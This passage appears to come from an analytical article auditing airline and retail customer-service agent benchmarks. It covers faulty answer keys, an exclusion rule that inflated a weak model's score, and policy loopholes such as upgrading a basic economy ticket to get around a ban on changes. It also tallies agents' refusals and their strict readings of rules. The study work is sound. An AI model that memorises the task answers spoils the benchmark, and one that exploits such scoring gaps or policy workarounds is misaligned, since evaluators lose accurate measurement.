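The auditors also disagree about what the policy requires. *SABER* says that a customer can exchange an item only for a different version of it, so a reference that exchanges an item for itself is wrong. Yano and colleagues found three tasks that required the agent to refuse such an exchange, concluded that the policy does not forbid it, and changed the tasks to allow it. Cao also considered such exchanges and did not count them as a loophole.

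A few corrections may introduce new errors. In one airline task, a customer says the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference only looks up the booking, while the corrected one in *SABER* cancels it. The policy allows cancellation only if the booking meets one of four conditions, and approval by phone is not one of them. Unless this booking meets one of the four, the correction rewards an agent for believing an unchecked claim, which Sierra counts as a failure in banking tasks.

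### Faulty tasks and strong agents

Yano and colleagues also published scores that can be used to measure how much faulty tasks affect different agents' results. Before making any repairs, they ran each task in the English version three times and reported separate scores for the six airline tasks they later repaired. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Agent | Failed airline runs (of 150) | On the six faulty tasks | Share |
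|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19 | 12 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 15 | 14% |

The six faulty tasks are 12% of the airline domain but account for about two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 failed runs. Anyone who categorized those failures without checking the answer key would mostly be describing faults in the tasks. The weakest agent failed these tasks too, but it also failed many others.

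GLM-5.2's share is partly a result of how Yano and colleagues searched for faults. They concentrated on tasks that this model failed in at least two of three runs, so the tasks they repaired were bound to be ones it often failed. This bias does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used in the search. Its successes on the repaired tasks rose from 5 of 18 runs before the repairs to 14 of 18 after, even though the repaired versions were in Japanese, in which it did worse on the tasks that needed no repair.

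The agent may have caused some of the 13 failures itself, since it failed four runs even after the repairs. In retail, 15 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 64 failures (23%) were on the twelve faulty tasks.

Translating a benchmark can introduce faults. For comparison, Yano and colleagues produced a second Japanese version with Nguyen and colleagues' mostly automatic method. On its retail tasks, the judge attributed 110 of the two agents' 192 failures (57%) to the evaluation, mainly because the tool descriptions were in Japanese but the tools still expected English values. If Nguyen and colleagues' own translations have the same mismatch, it could explain part of the rise in argument errors they found in other languages.

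### Agents that do nothing

Some benchmark faults let agents pass when they should fail. If the reference outcome is an unchanged database and the task doesn't require the agent to give the user any particular information, an agent that calls no tools and gives no useful answer can pass.

The corrections in *SABER* include four airline tasks where the original reference left the database unchanged but the corrected one requires a write action. In one of them, the agent should move several flights and charge the difference to a particular card. Under the original answer key, an agent that did this failed, while an agent that did nothing matched the expected database. (One of the four is the doubtful cancellation approved by phone.)

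Correcting a task can also raise the success rate of an agent that does nothing. Two of the original reference solutions gave a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. Sierra's 2026 version removed both certificates, and the customer now refuses to change or cancel the flight. The correct result is therefore an unchanged database, which an agent can reach either by understanding the compensation rule or by never looking at the booking.

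Yano and colleagues found a more serious problem in how the benchmark handles empty responses and malformed tool calls. It treats them as technical faults, retries the run up to three times, and excludes the run from the score if the problem persists. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty responses, yet its airline score was 93.3%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%.

When Yano and colleagues counted these responses as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 85.3% to 50.9% in retail, from 98.7% to 52.0% in telecom, and to 28.7% in airline. The best models' scores changed by only a few points. The flaw also affects error breakdowns, because a researcher who starts from the benchmark's list of failures will miss the runs it left out.

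### Five kinds of policy loophole

A task with a reasonable reference outcome can still be unfair if the policy also supports a different outcome. Cao distinguishes this kind of loophole from a wrong reference outcome, which no reading of the policy allows. Fixing a loophole requires clarifying the policy or accepting more than one outcome, while a wrong reference outcome needs to be corrected.

Cao's audit had two stages. The first, done before looking at any agent's behaviour, checked whether each policy clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. An AI tool flagged possible ambiguities, and a person decided which ones counted.

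The second stage examines tasks that agents failed. A task counts as affected if the agent relied on a clause that is ambiguous or doesn't cover the situation, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision. The audit found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and 2 in the retail policy.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy does not address the situation | May the agent cancel and rebook a ticket that it cannot change? | 4 |
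| Silence on an edge case | The policy covers the subject but omits a particular condition | Can a customer who keeps a delayed flight get compensation? | 6 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules contradict each other | Does an insurance condition limit the cancellation or only the refund? | 0 |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something undefined | When exactly do the "last 24 hours" begin? | 4 |
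| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether the agent may apply them one after another | May the agent upgrade a ticket and then change the flight? | 3 |

The "conflicting clauses" type has no confirmed cases. Cao's only candidate was the insurance example, but no reading of the policy allows its reference outcome.

### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

Ivan Rossi has basic economy tickets for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami, and he wants a nonstop flight on the same day. Under the policy, "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but customers can change cabins on any reservation, including basic economy, "without changing the flights".

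An agent could upgrade the tickets to economy, leaving the flights as they are, and then change the flights under the economy rules. The policy allows each step on its own but does not say whether a ticket sold as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade. The phrase "without changing the flights" could describe a cabin change, or it could be a condition meant to prevent this workaround.

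Cao examined four runs each of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the task. All three models found the two-step route of upgrading first and then making the change. GPT-5 and Mistral treated it as allowed, while Kimi refused on the grounds that the ban on changes still applied. The reference outcome requires the two-step route, so Kimi's refusal counted as a failure.

Only one of the 12 runs succeeded, but the ambiguity does not explain all 11 failures. In one run each, the three models combined the upgrade and the new flight in a single tool call. All three runs scored 0, although Cao says they reached the same final state. In another run, GPT-5 made both calls correctly but also updated the passenger details. *SABER* fixes part of the problem by accepting either one call or two.

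A second task has the opposite reference outcome: the agent must refuse every request. A customer with a basic economy ticket has a family emergency and asks for a refund, then a later flight, then insurance. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade in one run and failed. An agent that always considers the upgrade legitimate can therefore pass Ivan's task and fail this one, while an agent that never allows it does the reverse.

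Sierra's 2026 version changes the customers rather than the policy. Ivan now asks for the upgrade followed by the flight change, and the customer with the emergency refuses any upgrade. Cao says that this gives the same clause two opposite meanings. The revised tasks are compatible, however, if an agent may use the workaround only when the customer wants it. Cao suggests a similar rule, that the agent should not propose the upgrade for this purpose unless the customer asks for it. Without such a rule in the policy, any new task where the customer would accept an upgrade will have the same ambiguity.

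### Seven affected airline tasks

Cao found loopholes that affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks. The table shows how many of four runs each model passed on the 2025 versions.

| Task | Situation | Reference outcome | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delayed flight, one passenger | Give a $50 certificate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Delayed flight, false claim of Gold status | Give no compensation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
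| 13 | New destination for a basic economy ticket | Transfer to a human | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 27 | Delayed flight, three passengers | Give a $150 certificate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | Flights to JFK instead of LaGuardia | Change the reservation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | Ivan's nonstop flight | Upgrade, then change the flight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | Family emergency, basic economy | Refuse all requests | 2 | 3 | 1 |

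The models passed 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the other 43. GPT-5 had the largest gap, with 32% on the affected tasks and 65% on the rest, while Kimi and Mistral each scored about 5 points lower on the affected tasks. Excluding these tasks raises GPT-5's airline score from 60.0% to 64.5% and its lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

Cao argues that the tasks cannot simply be harder, because the strongest model should then have lost the least. The models were also less consistent on these tasks. Variance across four runs of the same task averaged 0.110, compared with 0.068 on other tasks, on a scale where 0 means all four runs agree and 0.25 means an even split.

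The way Cao selected the tasks contributes to both differences. Cao looked for failures in the second stage, so a task that every model always passes would not qualify, but the other 43 can include such tasks. Some failures were also unrelated to the policy. Kimi's four runs on Task 2 ended in repeated tool errors or missing data before it decided anything about compensation, and three of its runs on Task 27 also ended in tool errors.

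### Why the retail tools close the gaps

The retail policy is ambiguous too. It lets the agent call the exchange or modification tools only once per order, but doesn't specify whether a failed call counts. It also doesn't specify what a customer can do with an order after the agent has modified it.

Neither gap affected a retail task, because the tools enforce one reading of the rule. After a modification, the order's status is no longer plain "pending", so the tools reject further changes.

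The airline tools leave more of the checking to the agent than the retail tools do. Cao counts 18 validation checks in the airline tools and 32 in the retail tools. An airline reservation can still be changed after an upgrade, and the airline policy contains two warnings that the system does not check whether a customer qualifies. The retail rules are also easier to build into software, because most depend on whether an order is pending or delivered, while airline cancellations can depend on the booking time, cabin, insurance and reason for cancelling.

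Cao concludes that a loophole affects scores only when the policy is ambiguous and the tools allow more than one reading. The comparison between domains cannot show how much each factor matters, because the airline domain has both the more complicated policy and the more permissive tools. To help separate the two factors, researchers could add a check to the airline tools that blocks flight changes after an upgrade from basic economy and leave the policy text unchanged.

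### Should a careful agent read the rules strictly?

Some of these loopholes may be rules that a careful agent should read strictly. Under the compensation rule, an agent can offer a certificate for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The customers in Tasks 2 and 27 get certificates without changing or cancelling anything. Cao considers it defensible to read "after" as describing the usual order of events rather than a requirement.

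*SABER* treats both certificates as plain errors, Sierra removed them, and Princeton lists certificates without the required preconditions among its reasons for dropping tasks. On that view, GPT-5 was right to withhold the certificate. In one run of Task 27, it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150, but failed because the reference outcome left the flights unchanged.

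Cao replies that the rule must be ambiguous if the original annotator and Sierra's later reviewers reached opposite conclusions. But an annotator can also get a clear rule wrong. Other reference outcomes contain the wrong passenger names, and nobody treats those errors as evidence that the names were ambiguous.

The choice has a large effect on Cao's main comparison. If Tasks 2 and 27 count as having wrong reference outcomes, five affected tasks remain, with 30 successes in 60 runs (50%), almost the same as the 51% elsewhere. GPT-5 still succeeds less often on these five tasks (45%) than on its other tasks, but Kimi succeeds more often (60%).

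Task 29 may not be a loophole either. Its original reference answer changes the destination from LaGuardia to JFK, although the policy forbids changing the destination. Unless "destination" means the city rather than the airport, this reference answer is also wrong. Without Task 29, GPT-5 passes 9 of 16 runs (56%) on the remaining four tasks. With so few runs, the difference from its 65% pass rate elsewhere could easily be due to chance.

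The objection is weaker for Ivan's ticket, because the customer would pay for the upgrade and no rule forbids either step. A cautious employee might still refuse or ask a supervisor, since an airline that sells a cheap ticket with a ban on changes may not want agents to suggest a way around it. But an agent that read the rules strictly would have failed this task under the original answer key, as Kimi did, so reading every rule strictly does not protect an agent from losing points on ambiguous tasks.

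### How relabelling changes the share of wrong decisions

If researchers moved these runs out of the agent's column, the remaining error shares would change differently in airline and retail.

In the airline domain, most of the disputed runs look like wrong decisions, because the agent refuses when the reference solution includes an action, or acts when it includes none. GPT-5 failed 80 of its 200 airline runs, and 19 of those failures were on Cao's seven tasks. Cao's descriptions show that at least 14 of the 19 involved a different kind of action from the reference, such as withholding a certificate or booking a separate flight. Those 14 runs alone add 17.5 percentage points to the share of GPT-5's airline failures that count as wrong decisions.

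Nobody has labelled all 80 failures, so the corrected share of wrong decisions is unknown. Suppose a reader had labelled 32 of them, or 40%, as wrong decisions, including all 14 disputed runs. Removing those 14 would leave 18 of 66, or 27%. A reader who accepted only the certificate tasks as faulty would remove eight runs, leaving 24 of 72, or 33%.

In retail, faulty answer keys more often make an agent's arguments look wrong. Ten of the 18 retail corrections in *SABER* seem to change the final database. Seven of these correct a value, such as an item number, a payment card or a reason for cancelling, and three correct the type of action.

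*SABER* reports a ceiling of 92%, which implies that no agent could pass about nine of the retail tasks. If GPT-4o attempted the same faulty tasks in 2024, the benchmark caused about nine of the 36 failures that Yao and colleagues classified. If six of those nine were labelled "wrong argument" and three "wrong decision", roughly the same split as in the corrections, removing them would leave each category with 6 of 27 failures (22%). Wrong arguments were originally 12 of 36 (33%), and wrong decisions 9 of 36 (25%).
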